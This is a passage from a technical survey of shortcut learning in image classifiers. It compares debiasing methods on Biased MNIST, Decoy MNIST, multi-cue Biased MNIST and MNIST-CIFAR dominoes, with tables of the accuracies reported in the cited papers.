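They did not reproduce LearnedMixin, and they say its published code does not combine the two networks as the method's inventors described. LearnedMixin's scores in the original comparison, including the near-zero diagonal, may therefore come from a variant of the method.

ReBias helps only in a narrow range of cue strengths. It beats ordinary training by 11 to 13 points at 0.999 and 0.997 and by less than 3 at 0.995, but at 0.990 and below it does slightly worse. Chakraborty and Das conclude that this weakens the paper's central claim. The losses are all below half a point, though, so ReBias does little harm where it is not needed. More importantly, ordinary training already reaches 93.6% with 1,200 counterexamples, which leaves few errors for any method to remove.

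Ordinary training still scores 98.4% when the cue strength is 0.85, the average in Arjovsky and colleagues' training environments, largely because Biased MNIST has no flipped labels.

### Ordinary training with a different recipe

At a correlation of 0.997, ordinary training scored 33.4% in the original paper, 48.6% in the reproduction, and 62.5% and 66.1% in later work. At each of the other three strengths, the scores differ by at most about eight points. De Moura Matos and colleagues obtained the 66.1% with the architecture of Bahng and colleagues but a different training recipe. They used stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser than Adam, with batches of 100 images and a learning rate that stayed high for the first 80 of 100 epochs.

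Their ordinary network therefore did slightly better than ReBias in the original paper (64.2%). Bahng and colleagues trained both of their networks with the same recipe, so this doesn't show that ReBias has no effect. But changing the recipe alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy by as much as ReBias did, so a method's gain at a correlation of 0.997 is meaningful only against a baseline from the same paper.

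The table of earlier results in De Moura Matos and colleagues copies RUBi's original figures in the wrong order, giving 43.0% at a correlation of 0.995 and 90.4% at 0.997. This makes RUBi appear to improve as the cue gets stronger.

### Later methods, with and without colour labels

Several later methods score far above ReBias, but most of them are trained with a label for the background colour of every image, which ReBias does not use. The table gives cue-neutral accuracies, averaged over repeated runs, from the papers that introduced or extended each method.

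| Method | Colour labels in training | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBias (2020) | no, but a colour-only network | 88.1% | 76.0% | 64.2% | 22.7% |
| EnD (2021) | yes | 96.0% | 93.9% | 83.7% | 52.3% |
| U-EnD (2022) | no | 93.5% | 92.9% | 85.9% | 55.3% |
| FairKL (2022) | yes | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 90.5% |
| BISE (2026) | yes | 96.1% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 15.7% |
| BISE with further training (2026) | yes | 98.1% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% |
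| BISE with guessed colours (2026) | no | 95.8% | 92.0% | 90.4% | – |

EnD adds two terms to the loss. One pushes apart the internal representations of images with the same background, and the other pulls together those of images of the same digit on different backgrounds. U-EnD, the version that Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto propose, replaces the colour labels with guesses. It trains an ordinary network for ten epochs, groups the images by the network's internal representations and treats each group as a colour. When they trained that first network for the full 80 epochs, accuracy at a correlation of 0.995 fell from 92.9% to 74.4%. By then the network had begun to learn the digits, so the groups no longer matched the colours.

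*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) introduces FairKL and uses it with a contrastive loss, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. For each image, FairKL compares the distances to same-digit images on the same background with the distances to same-digit images on other backgrounds. It penalises any difference in the average or spread of these distances, whereas EnD controls only the averages.

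FairKL's 90.5% accuracy at a correlation of 0.999 shows that the training set has enough counterexamples if the method can identify them, so ordinary training does not fail there for lack of information. Most of the gain comes from the penalty, which scored 79.9% when added to the ordinary classification loss. The contrastive loss alone scored 33.2%.

BISE takes an ordinary network that has already learned to rely on colour and removes some of its filters without changing the remaining weights. To choose which filters to remove, it weights the training images so that counterexamples carry 90% of the total, as they would in a cue-neutral set. At ρ = 0.99 one counterexample then counts about 900 times as much as a matching image, and at 0.997 about 3,000 times. BISE also has a term that reduces the information about colour in the network's features, but this adds little to the weighting. At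 0.99, BISE scored 96.0% with the weighting alone, 91.1% with the other term alone and 96.1% with both.

These experiments help explain why ordinary training collapses. At a correlation of 0.997, removing about a third of the weights raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.8%, so the network had already learned to recognise digits, but colour was overriding what it had learned. At 0.999, the same procedure reached only 15.7%, and an older pruning method that uses cue-neutral training data to select the weights reached 19.9%. The network had apparently learned almost nothing about shape that pruning could recover, and accuracy reached 60.5% only after further training of the remaining weights.

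BISE matches or slightly exceeds FairKL only at 0.990, where both are near 98%. Among the earlier methods that De Moura Matos and colleagues list, the best at the three weaker correlation strengths is a 2021 method by Hong and Yang that also uses colour labels, which scores 98.1%, 97.7% and 97.3%. These scores depend on randomly changing the colours of the training images and adding extra copies of the counterexamples. Without these steps, Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues obtained only 95.0%, 88.2% and 82.8%. Randomly changing the colours weakens the cue directly, but a researcher must know that the cue is a colour to choose that remedy.

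Colour labels matter less on this dataset than the table's second column suggests, because they are easy to predict. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a network for one epoch and used its predictions as the colour labels. The predictions were close to the true colours, and BISE's score fell by less than half a point.

A method without colour labels can still benefit from knowledge of the cue when researchers tune it. U-EnD needs a cue-neutral validation set to choose the weights of its two terms, and building that set requires knowing the colours. BISE uses a validation set to choose among the networks it produces. When De Moura Matos and colleagues took the final network instead and also used guessed colours, BISE scored 95.4%, 90.6% and 90.0% at the three weaker correlations.

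## Patches and several cues at once: Decoy MNIST and the multi-cue Biased MNIST

In the tasks above, the cue is a colour that covers the digit or the whole background. Decoy MNIST puts the cue in a separate small square, where a researcher can see it and block it. The multi-cue version of Biased MNIST puts seven cues in every image, so blocking one still leaves the other six.

### A grey square in one corner

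Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a 4 × 4 square to a randomly chosen corner of every MNIST image. In the training set, the square's grey level is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 gets a white square (255) and a 9 gets a nearly black one (30). In the test set, the grey level is random. The cue strength in training is 1.0, so a model can fit the training labels from the square alone.

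The network had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On plain MNIST, it scored 98% on the training set and 96% on the test set. With the squares added, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test set. If the test squares take the same ten grey levels, a network that always followed the square would score 10%. The 55% score therefore suggests that the network followed the square for about half of its answers.

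Ross and colleagues think the network did better than chance partly because the decoy rule is not simple and digits are not very complex. The network has to measure the square's brightness fairly precisely, because the ten grey levels are only 25 steps apart, and the square can be in any of four corners. Ten distinct background colours are easier to tell apart. With ordinary training on the Biased MNIST of Bahng and colleagues, accuracy fell to 10.4% even though 60 counterexamples remained.

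The score also varies with the network and the exact layout. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports 60.1% with a convolutional network. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports 72.5% for a version with squares in all four corners, compared with 98.7% without squares.

### A penalty on marked pixels

The square and the digit occupy different pixels, so a map of the pixels that influence the network's answer can show whether the network relies on the square. The input gradient is one such map. It measures how much the output changes when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. Ross and colleagues compared it with LIME, a method that changes parts of an image many times and fits a simple model to the resulting answers. For a 7 that the network had classified as a 3, both maps highlighted the square. The gradient took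 0.000045 seconds per image and LIME took 1.54 seconds, so only the gradient is fast enough to recompute throughout training.

A researcher who knows where the square is can mark its pixels as irrelevant. Let A be a table with a row for each training image and a column for each pixel, containing 1 where the pixel is irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. In Decoy MNIST, each row has 16 ones and 768 zeros. Ross and colleagues then trained the network to

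minimise over θ: Σₙ loss(model_θ(xₙ), yₙ) + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives class k for image n, and x_nd is the value of pixel d in image n. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the last is a standard penalty on large weights. The middle term adds up the squared gradients at the marked pixels. It is zero if slightly changing the square's brightness does not affect the network's output, whatever the rest of the image shows.

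Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach, making the gradients large at the relevant pixels. They rejected it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because a confident network often has small gradients even for pixels it depends on. Blacking out the corners would be simpler, but they preferred a penalty because people may mark the wrong pixels, and a penalty only discourages the network from using them.

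With every square marked, the network was as accurate on the test set as the same network trained on plain MNIST. This required a suitable λ₁, which ordinary validation cannot find because the validation images contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the objective are about the same size. In their experiments, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a much larger one reduced accuracy to chance. The gradient penalty can have such a rule because the marks already identify the cue, whereas IRM has no comparable rule that works without the test environment.

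The penalty controls only the slope of the output at the training images, so in theory a network could still give a different answer for each of the ten grey levels if its output stayed flat around each one. The recovered test accuracy suggests that these networks did not do this.

Ross and colleagues also tried the method without marks supplied in advance. They trained a network, marked every pixel whose gradient was at least 67% of the largest in that image, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy MNIST, this second network already reached the plain-MNIST accuracy. Repeating the procedure yields a series of networks that use different features, and an expert must then choose among them. The choice matters because by the last round some of the gradients had returned to the squares.

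### The same penalties on a colour

Marking pixels as irrelevant does not work for a coloured digit. The same pixels carry the colour and the shape, so the network would have nothing left to classify by. Rieger and colleagues tested this case with a task that gives each of the ten digits its own colour in training, without exceptions, and inverts the colours in the test. They compared the gradient penalty with expected gradients (a penalty on a different measure of each pixel's influence) and their own method, CDEP.

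CDEP splits the network's output into the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and the part that comes from the rest, and penalises the first part if it differs from a target. For the grey squares, the group is the square and the target is zero. For colour, Rieger and colleagues set the target to zero for the contribution of each single pixel, because one pixel can show colour but only a group of pixels can show shape.

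| Method | Decoy MNIST | Coloured digits, colours inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected gradients | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| CDEP | 97.2% | 31.0% |

The scores are averages over thirty runs. All three penalties nearly solve the patch task, but only CDEP beats guessing on the colour task, and its 31% is still poor for reading digits. Expected gradients reached 10% only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer to every image. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to greyscale would solve the colour task. They kept the colour to measure how much a penalty can reduce a network's reliance on it.

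The patch result also depends on how the patch is built. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) uses a version of Decoy MNIST that places a colour block beside the digit, on a randomly chosen side. There, the gradient penalty did about as well as methods that make the network robust to changes in the marked pixels. Both beat ordinary training, and combining them did far better than either alone.

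Rieger and colleagues then turned to photographs of skin lesions. About half of the 19,372 benign images contain a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the 2,282 malignant ones do. The researchers located the patches automatically by their unusual colour. The table gives the AUC on test images without patches. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.

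| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, all images | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, only images without patches | 0.88 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 |
| CDEP | 0.89 |

The gradient penalty had the highest score on Decoy MNIST and the lowest on the lesion images. This may be partly because its memory use forced Rieger and colleagues to train with small batches and kept them from searching widely for better settings. The patches also did much less harm than the grey squares in Decoy MNIST, which left little for any method to correct. Every image with a patch is benign, but only about 19% of the images without one are malignant, so the network still has to learn what a malignant lesion looks like.

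### Patch against background at equal cue strength

Decoy MNIST has no counterexamples to its cue, whereas most colour tasks have some, so comparing their scores does not show which kind of cue models learn more readily. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) gave three cues the same strength, 0.9, and used only 200 training images per digit.

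- In the background version, one of ten colours fills the background.
- In the patch version, a 5 × 5 grid of coloured patches fills the background. The top-left patch has the colour for the label and the others are random.
- In the split version, vertical stripes carry a pair of colours that encodes the label, with a random stripe in the middle. This version uses the digits 1 to 8, merged into four classes.

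The fourth column uses the drop in accuracy between the two tests to estimate how many answers the cue determined. If the cue determined every answer, accuracy would fall by 80 points with ten classes and by 65 with four.

| Cue | Ordinary training, same-strength test | Ordinary training, cue-neutral test | Answers decided by the cue | Clark and colleagues' method, cue-neutral test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
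| Background | 95.5% | 67.8% | about 35% | 81.2% |
| Patch | 90.3% | 58.5% | about 40% | 74.3% |
| Split | 94.7% | 88.8% | about 9% | 92.4% |

A patch is therefore about as strong a shortcut as a full background of the same cue strength. Scores in the patch row are lower partly because of the random patches, which probably make the digits harder to read, as Clark and colleagues suggest. The network relied far less on the split cue, which it can only use by combining two colours.

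One method trains a small network and a large one together and adds their predictions. An extra loss encourages the small network to learn the simple patterns, which leaves the harder ones to the large network, and only the large network is used in the test. The method needs no marks and no cue labels. On the patch version, it beat a comparison method that used information about the cue (73.0%). On photographs of animals with misleading backgrounds, it raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.0%, while a method that used information about the backgrounds reached 87.7%.

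### Seven cues in every image

Every task above has a single cue. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, argue that this makes the tasks too easy, because photographs contain many cues and nobody can list them all. Their Biased MNIST shares only its name and its ten classes with the earlier dataset. Each image is a 3 × 3 grid with the target digit in one cell, and seven properties of the image depend on the label:

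- the background colour
- the colour of the digit
- the position of the digit in the grid
- the shape of the distracting objects in the other cells
- the colour of those objects
- the type of texture
- the colour of the texture

Each property takes the value assigned to the image's digit with probability 0.7 and one of the nine other values otherwise. The description gives every property ten values, although the grid has only nine positions. In the test set the probability is 0.1 for each property, so none of them helps predict the digit.

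Seven cues of strength 0.7 are much stronger together than one alone. In the reproduction by Chakraborty and Das, ordinary training still reached 98.4% accuracy with a single background colour cue of strength 0.85. If the seven cues are drawn independently, a classifier that took a vote among them would get about 98% of the training images right without using the digit, and only about one image in 4,600 would contradict all seven.

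Shrestha and colleagues compared ordinary training with seven methods, using the same network for all of them. Five of the methods need cue labels, and the other two do not. Of the five, Group DRO, IRMv1 and RUBi appeared in the tasks above, though RUBi's cue-only network here uses the cue labels. Upweighting gives each combination of digit and cue the same total weight, and Learning Not to Learn trains the features so that a second network cannot predict the cue from them. Of the two methods that work without cue labels, Learning from Failure trains one network to rely even more on easy features, then trains a second network with more weight on the images the first gets wrong. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, so that one easily learned feature does not stop the network from learning others.

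They also ran every method on two photographic tasks. In CelebA, the network decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the cue is gender, because only 0.86% of the training images show blond men. In GQA, it answers questions about photographs, and many kinds of cue are present at once. The CelebA column weights the four combinations of hair colour and gender equally, and the GQA column averages accuracy on frequent and rare answers.

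| Method | Cue labels | Biased MNIST, seven cues | CelebA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 42.0% | 80.3% | 44.8% |
| Upweighting | yes | 30.1% | 87.4% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | yes | 27.2% | 88.5% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | yes | 38.9% | 87.2% | 24.1% |
| Learning Not to Learn | yes | 40.6% | 79.2% | 28.6% |
| IRMv1 | yes | 38.7% | 79.8% | 39.3% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 56.6% | 77.8% | 45.1% |
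| Spectral decoupling | no | 41.3% | 88.6% | 46.9% |

For methods that use cue labels, the Biased MNIST and GQA columns average several experiments, each with a different cue labelled. No method did well on every dataset. Group DRO was among the best on CelebA and the worst on Biased MNIST, while Learning from Failure led on Biased MNIST and came last on CelebA. Shrestha and colleagues ran the photographic experiments only once, so small differences in those results mean little.

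IRMv1's result is weak evidence about IRM, because Shrestha and colleagues used the combinations of digit and cue as its environments. Each environment therefore contains a single digit, which leaves no link between cue and label to compare. They also list a penalty weight of 0.01 for this dataset, at which IRMv1 is practically the same as ordinary training.

### Hidden cues

A method that uses cue labels gets information only about the labelled cues. To see what happens to the unlabelled cues, Shrestha and colleagues labelled one of the seven at a time. For each cue, they compared accuracy on test images where the cue matches the digit with accuracy on images where it does not. A large gap means the network relies on the cue. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for ordinary training, for RUBi with only the background colour labelled, and for Learning from Failure.

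| Cue | Ordinary training | RUBi, background colour labelled | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 31.2 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Digit colour | 35.9 | 34.2 | 28.4 |
| Distractor shape | 30.0 | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Distractor colour | 29.5 | 32.9 | 19.5 |
| Texture type | 30.3 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| Texture colour | 25.5 | 27.7 | 20.5 |
| Digit position | 6.7 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

RUBi nearly removed the effect of the labelled cue but left the effects of the hidden ones about the same. Its cue-neutral accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training. Shrestha and colleagues' statement that all the methods with cue labels fall below ordinary training is true only of the averages. RUBi beat ordinary training with four of the seven choices of labelled cue, and its lowest accuracy, 24.0%, came when the labelled cue was digit colour. Learning from Failure leads because it reduced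 six of the seven gaps without any cue labels.

Digit position has a small gap in every column because an ordinary convolutional network can barely detect where in the image a pattern lies. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the position gaps rose from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6 points. So a cue in the data does harm only if the network can detect it, and a more capable network may rely on cues that a weaker one does not use.

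### More labels and different tuning data

If hidden cues are the problem, labelling more of them should help. Shrestha and colleagues labelled one cue, then two, and so on up to all seven. The table gives cue-neutral accuracies for four of these seven steps.

| Method | 1 cue labelled | 3 cues | 5 cues | 7 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | 21.5% | 12.6% | 38.8% | 44.0% |
| Group DRO | 25.2% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.6% |
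| RUBi | 34.5% | 11.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 44.1% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| IRMv1 | 38.3% | 24.9% | 28.4% | 21.8% |

Four of the five methods did worse with all seven cues labelled than with one, and two of them fell to chance accuracy. Only upweighting recovered, to two points above ordinary training. With seven labelled cues, most combinations of digit and cues probably contain a single image, so most images get the same weight and the method comes close to ordinary training. The other methods may also have been hurt by their settings, which Shrestha and colleagues tuned with only one labelled cue.

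The same pattern appeared on GQA. With two groups, frequent and rare answers, IRMv1 scored 47.2% and Group DRO 46.9%, a little above ordinary training's 44.8%. With 133,328 groups, their scores fell to 33.8% and 19.4%.

All these scores come from models that Shrestha and colleagues tuned on cue-neutral validation data, or its nearest equivalent. To test how much this matters, they defined a validation score that can favour common or rare groups:

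Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ_g p_g^α

Here p_g is the share of images in group g and Acc_g is the accuracy on that group. With α = 1 the score weights groups by their share of the training data, with α = 0 it weights them equally, and with α = −1 it weights the rarest groups most. Nine models were trained per method, with different learning rates and weight penalties, and the score was used with α values from −1 to 2 to choose among them.

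On CelebA, the choice of α strongly affected accuracy on blond men for upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, three of the four methods that helped there. Learning Not to Learn and IRMv1 were stable but no better than ordinary training. With its published setting, Learning from Failure scored 86% on the rarest group but poorly on the rest, so Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. On the digits, one combination of learning rate and weight penalty was best for nearly every method, and accuracy dropped sharply with the others.

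On CelebA, Group DRO raised accuracy on blond men from 42.8% to 80.0%, but lowered it on men with other hair colours from 99.3% to 91.2%. Shrestha and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods shift answers towards the rare class without learning to recognise hair colour better.

### When one cue gives way to another

When a task has only one cue, a network that stops using it has little left to use except the digit, but when there are two, it can switch to the other. The clearest case of this switching in the results of Shrestha and colleagues is RUBi with several labelled cues. The table shows accuracy on images where an unlabelled cue matches the digit and on images where it does not.

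| Labelled cues | Overall accuracy | Unlabelled cue | Cue matches | Cue does not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor shape, texture type, digit colour | 11.0% | background colour | 48.9% | 6.8% |
| | | distractor colour | 46.8% | 7.2% |
| | | texture colour | 41.0% | 7.6% |
| The same and background colour | 10.0% | distractor colour | 59.4% | 4.6% |
| | | texture colour | 48.0% | 5.6% |
| The same and texture colour | 9.8% | distractor colour | 88.2% | 1.2% |

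As more cues were labelled, the network depended more on the unlabelled ones. With five cues labelled, it relied almost completely on the colour of the distracting objects, although that colour indicated the correct digit in only 70% of the training images.

Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, found the same switch in a method that uses no labels. Their Multi-Color MNIST has two background colours, one on the left with a cue strength of 0.99 and one on the right with 0.95. They compared ordinary training, Learning from Failure and their own method, DebiAN.

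| Left colour | Right colour | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| matches | does not match | 97.1% | 4.7% | 95.6% |
| does not match | matches | 27.5% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| does not match | does not match | 5.2% | 5.1% | 16.0% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way relied on the left colour, while those trained with Learning from Failure relied on the right colour. The method's first network had learned only the left colour, so the method gave extra weight to images in which that colour does not match the digit. A training set of 60,000 would contain about 600 such images, and the right colour would match the digit in all but 30 of them, which makes it a strong shortcut there.

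On the seven-cue digits, Learning from Failure reduced its reliance on nearly all the cues at once, probably because the cues are equally strong and so its first network learned several of them. In Multi-Color MNIST, the stronger cue hid the weaker one.

DebiAN repeats the search for cues throughout training. One network splits the images of each class into two groups so that the classifier's performance differs as much as possible between them, and the classifier then gives more weight to the group on which it does worse. When the classifier stops using one cue, the first network can find another. Li and colleagues report an unweighted average over the four rows of 72.0% for DebiAN, 57.4% for ordinary training and 52.0% for Learning from Failure. If both colours were independent of the digit, 81% of the test images would fall in the last row, and the three averages weighted by row size would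 be about 29%, 16% and 14%.

Learning from Failure did no such damage on the face photographs that Li and colleagues used, where the task is to predict gender and the cues are lipstick and heavy makeup. For lipstick, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ordinary training, 55.3% with Learning from Failure and 61.7% with DebiAN. Lipstick and heavy makeup tend to occur on the same faces, so a method that weakens one cue probably weakens the other too. This cannot happen with two colours that the designer chooses separately.

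## MNIST-CIFAR dominoes: a digit joined to a photograph

In all the tasks above, the designer chose the digit as the core feature, so a network that relied on a colour or a patch was making a mistake. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a task with no designated core feature. Each image is a handwritten digit above a photograph, and either half is enough to determine the label. They found that networks use only the digit. They attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others.

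### The construction

Images in the first class show a 0 from MNIST above a car from CIFAR-10, and images in the second class show a 1 above a truck. A black border brings the digit to the size of the photograph, so each image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide. Later papers call these images dominoes.

The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 contains only 5,000 training photographs of cars and 5,000 of trucks, so each photograph must appear in about five dominoes. There are no flipped labels or counterexamples, so both halves have a cue strength of 1.0.

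The digits are easier to classify than the photographs. Almost any network can tell a 0 from a 1, while GoogLeNet, a standard convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy when Shah and colleagues trained it on the cars and trucks alone.

### Randomising one half at a time

Shah and colleagues tested which half a network uses by training it on intact dominoes, then replacing one half of every test image with the same half of another, randomly chosen image. The new half is still a real digit or photograph, but it is no longer correlated with the label. Accuracy drops to 50% if the network relied only on that half and stays the same if the network ignored it.

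They measured the result by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which is 1.0 for a perfect ranking of the two classes and about 0.5 for a random one. They tested four types of convolutional network on each of three choices of digits and objects. With the photographs randomised, the AUC stayed at 1.00 in all twelve cases. The table gives the AUC with the digits randomised.

| Network | 0 with car, 1 with truck | 1 with car, 4 with truck | 0 with airplane, 1 with ship |
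|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

AUC can detect a much weaker use of the photograph than accuracy can. Suppose a network always followed the digit but was slightly more confident when the photograph agreed. With random digits, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as if it ignored the photographs. But it would still rank trucks above cars among images with the same digit, and if it read the photographs perfectly, its AUC would be about 0.8. The measured AUCs are all between 0.50 and 0.54, so the photographs had almost no influence on the output.

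Shah and colleagues also compared the distributions of the networks' raw outputs before and after randomising the photographs, and the two essentially overlapped. A network is therefore just as confident about a 1 above a car as about a 1 above a truck. They consider this a problem in itself, because a network should be very confident only if all the evidence in the image agrees.

### What counts as simple

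Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature, a term often used vaguely in this literature, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. Fewer pieces mean a simpler feature.

They illustrate this with artificial data in which each feature is a single number. In a linear feature, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a five-band feature, the classes alternate across five bands along the line, so separating them takes four cuts. A seven-band feature takes six.

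One dataset has 50 features, one linear and 49 with five bands, and each of them determines the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear feature alone, and randomising the other 49 left the AUC at 1.0. The networks also relied only on the simplest feature when there were 249 complex features, and when the simplest was a five-band feature among seven-band ones. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the size of the initial weights made no difference. The same networks reached 100% accuracy from the banded features once Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature from the data, so the bands were not too hard to learn.

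They then made the simple, linear feature unreliable. In a tenth of the examples its value fell at random in the gap between the classes, so a classifier using only that feature could be at most 95% accurate. Each of 49 seven-band features still determined the label perfectly. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and about 50% when the linear feature was randomised. Each network's results were the best from 180 combinations of training settings. Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a seven-band feature that would have classified them correctly.

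Networks do not always rely on the simplest feature like this. In the clean-label coloured digits of Safaai and colleagues, the network mostly followed the digit, which predicted the label better than colour did. Digit shape and colour are probably much closer in difficulty than seven alternating bands and a single cut.

Shah and colleagues apply the definition of simplicity to the dominoes only by analogy. They treat the digits as the counterpart of the linear feature and the photographs as the counterpart of the bands, but they do not count how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate cars from trucks. On real images, "simple" therefore means little more than "easy for a network to learn".

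### Why the simple feature gets there first

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about a small version of the artificial data. The label y is +1 or −1, and the first input equals y. The second input is 0 when y is −1, and +1 or −1 at random when y is +1. It also determines the label, but two thresholds are needed to read the label from it. The many remaining inputs are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. According to the theorem, after a fixed number of training steps the network makes almost no errors on new data. By then its weights on the first input have grown large, while its weights on the second have barely moved from their tiny starting values. With d inputs, the weights on the first are larger by a factor of roughly √d.

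The proof shows where the gap comes from. Let w₁ and w₂ be one unit's weights on the first two inputs, s the size of its weights on the noise, v its fixed output weight and η the step size. Apart from sampling error, each step changes w₂ by

(ηv/4) · [Φ((w₁ + w₂)/s) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/s)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The two terms come from the two kinds of positive example, those with +1 in the second input and those with −1, which push the weight in opposite directions. As long as w₂ is near zero, the terms nearly cancel. Meanwhile w₁ changes by about ηv/2 at every step, always in the same direction. Once w₁ is large compared with s, both terms are close to 1 (or both close to 0, if w₁ is negative), and the push on w₂ disappears.

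By the end of the period the theorem covers, the network's outputs for correctly classified examples are close to 1, where the hinge loss used in the proof falls to zero. This leaves hardly any error from which the network could learn the second input. The same thing happened on Biased MNIST when the colour cue was strongest.

The theorem covers only this early period, with a large number of inputs and small initial weights. It shows that the model learns the simple feature first, but does not establish whether the other feature would catch up with longer training.

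### Where an attack lands

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker adds identically to every image to make a network misclassify them. Shah and colleagues computed one for a DenseNet121 trained on dominoes. The digit half received 99.3% of the total change allowed, and the attack needed to alter only a few pixels there.

This is consistent with the randomisation test. A classifier that used both halves would be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to change both. Shah and colleagues argue that simplicity bias may help explain why small perturbations fool networks so easily. In their view, it may also help explain why a perturbation made for one network often works on another, since different networks rely on the same simple feature.

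Shah and colleagues report that networks still relied on the digit after adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attacker has altered. This training raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to between 98% and 99%. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white digit on black survives such a change much better than a photograph does, so this kind of training does not push a network to use the photograph instead.

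### Neither half is wrong

The domino training set contains no evidence against using either half to predict the class. It has neither the differing environments of Coloured MNIST nor the counterexamples of Biased MNIST, and it contains only two of the four possible kinds of image. The table shows the class that each rule gives to all four.

| Image | In the training set | Digit rule | Photograph rule |
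|---|---|---|---|
| 0 above a car | yes | first class | first class |
| 1 above a truck | yes | second class | second class |
| 0 above a truck | no | first class | second class |
| 1 above a car | no | second class | first class |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly. So do two others, one that puts every mixed image in the first class and one that puts every mixed image in the second. Nothing in the data indicates whether the classes are "zero and one" or "car and truck". The digit becomes a shortcut only when the experimenter tests on mixed images and labels them by the photograph. If the experimenter labelled them by the digit instead, the same networks would score nearly 100%.

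A low score on mixed dominoes is therefore weak evidence that a network has made a mistake. Shah and colleagues' stronger criticism is that the network uses only one half when it could use both. Their example is a classifier for white swans and bears that uses only colour. It does well until it is shown a polar bear. If it had also learned shape, the conflict between shape and colour would at least have made it less confident.

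### Reading the photograph from the features

A network whose answers ignore the photograph may still have learned to recognise it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The upper half of each image, the shortcut cue, is a 0 or a 1. The lower half, the core feature, is a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress from a set of clothing pictures, or a car or a truck. They set the cue strength to 1.0, 0.99 or 0.95.

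They trained a small residual network (ResNet-20) from random weights for 500 epochs and measured its worst-group accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations. At a cue strength of 1.0, this accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of lower half, as expected if the network followed the digit rule, which is always wrong on mixed images.

Kirichenko and colleagues then tested the features, the numbers that the network passes to its last layer. That layer is a linear classifier, so they replaced it with a new one trained on the same features, using images in which the digit was independent of the label. If the new classifier identifies the lower half well, the features must contain information about it. The researchers preferred this test to blacking out the digit because a black upper half looks more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies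 on the digit could still base its prediction on the black area.

Some of the apparent success might come from image features that would help with any picture. As a baseline, they trained a network on the 0s and 1s alone and then retrained its last layer to classify the lower half. The table compares the two at a cue strength of 1.0.

| Lower half | Worst-group accuracy of the original network | Baseline: features from 0s and 1s only | Retrained last layer, cue strength 1.0 |
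|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 0% | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 0% | 92.1% | about the same as the baseline |
| Car or truck | 0% | 61.4% | about the same as the baseline |

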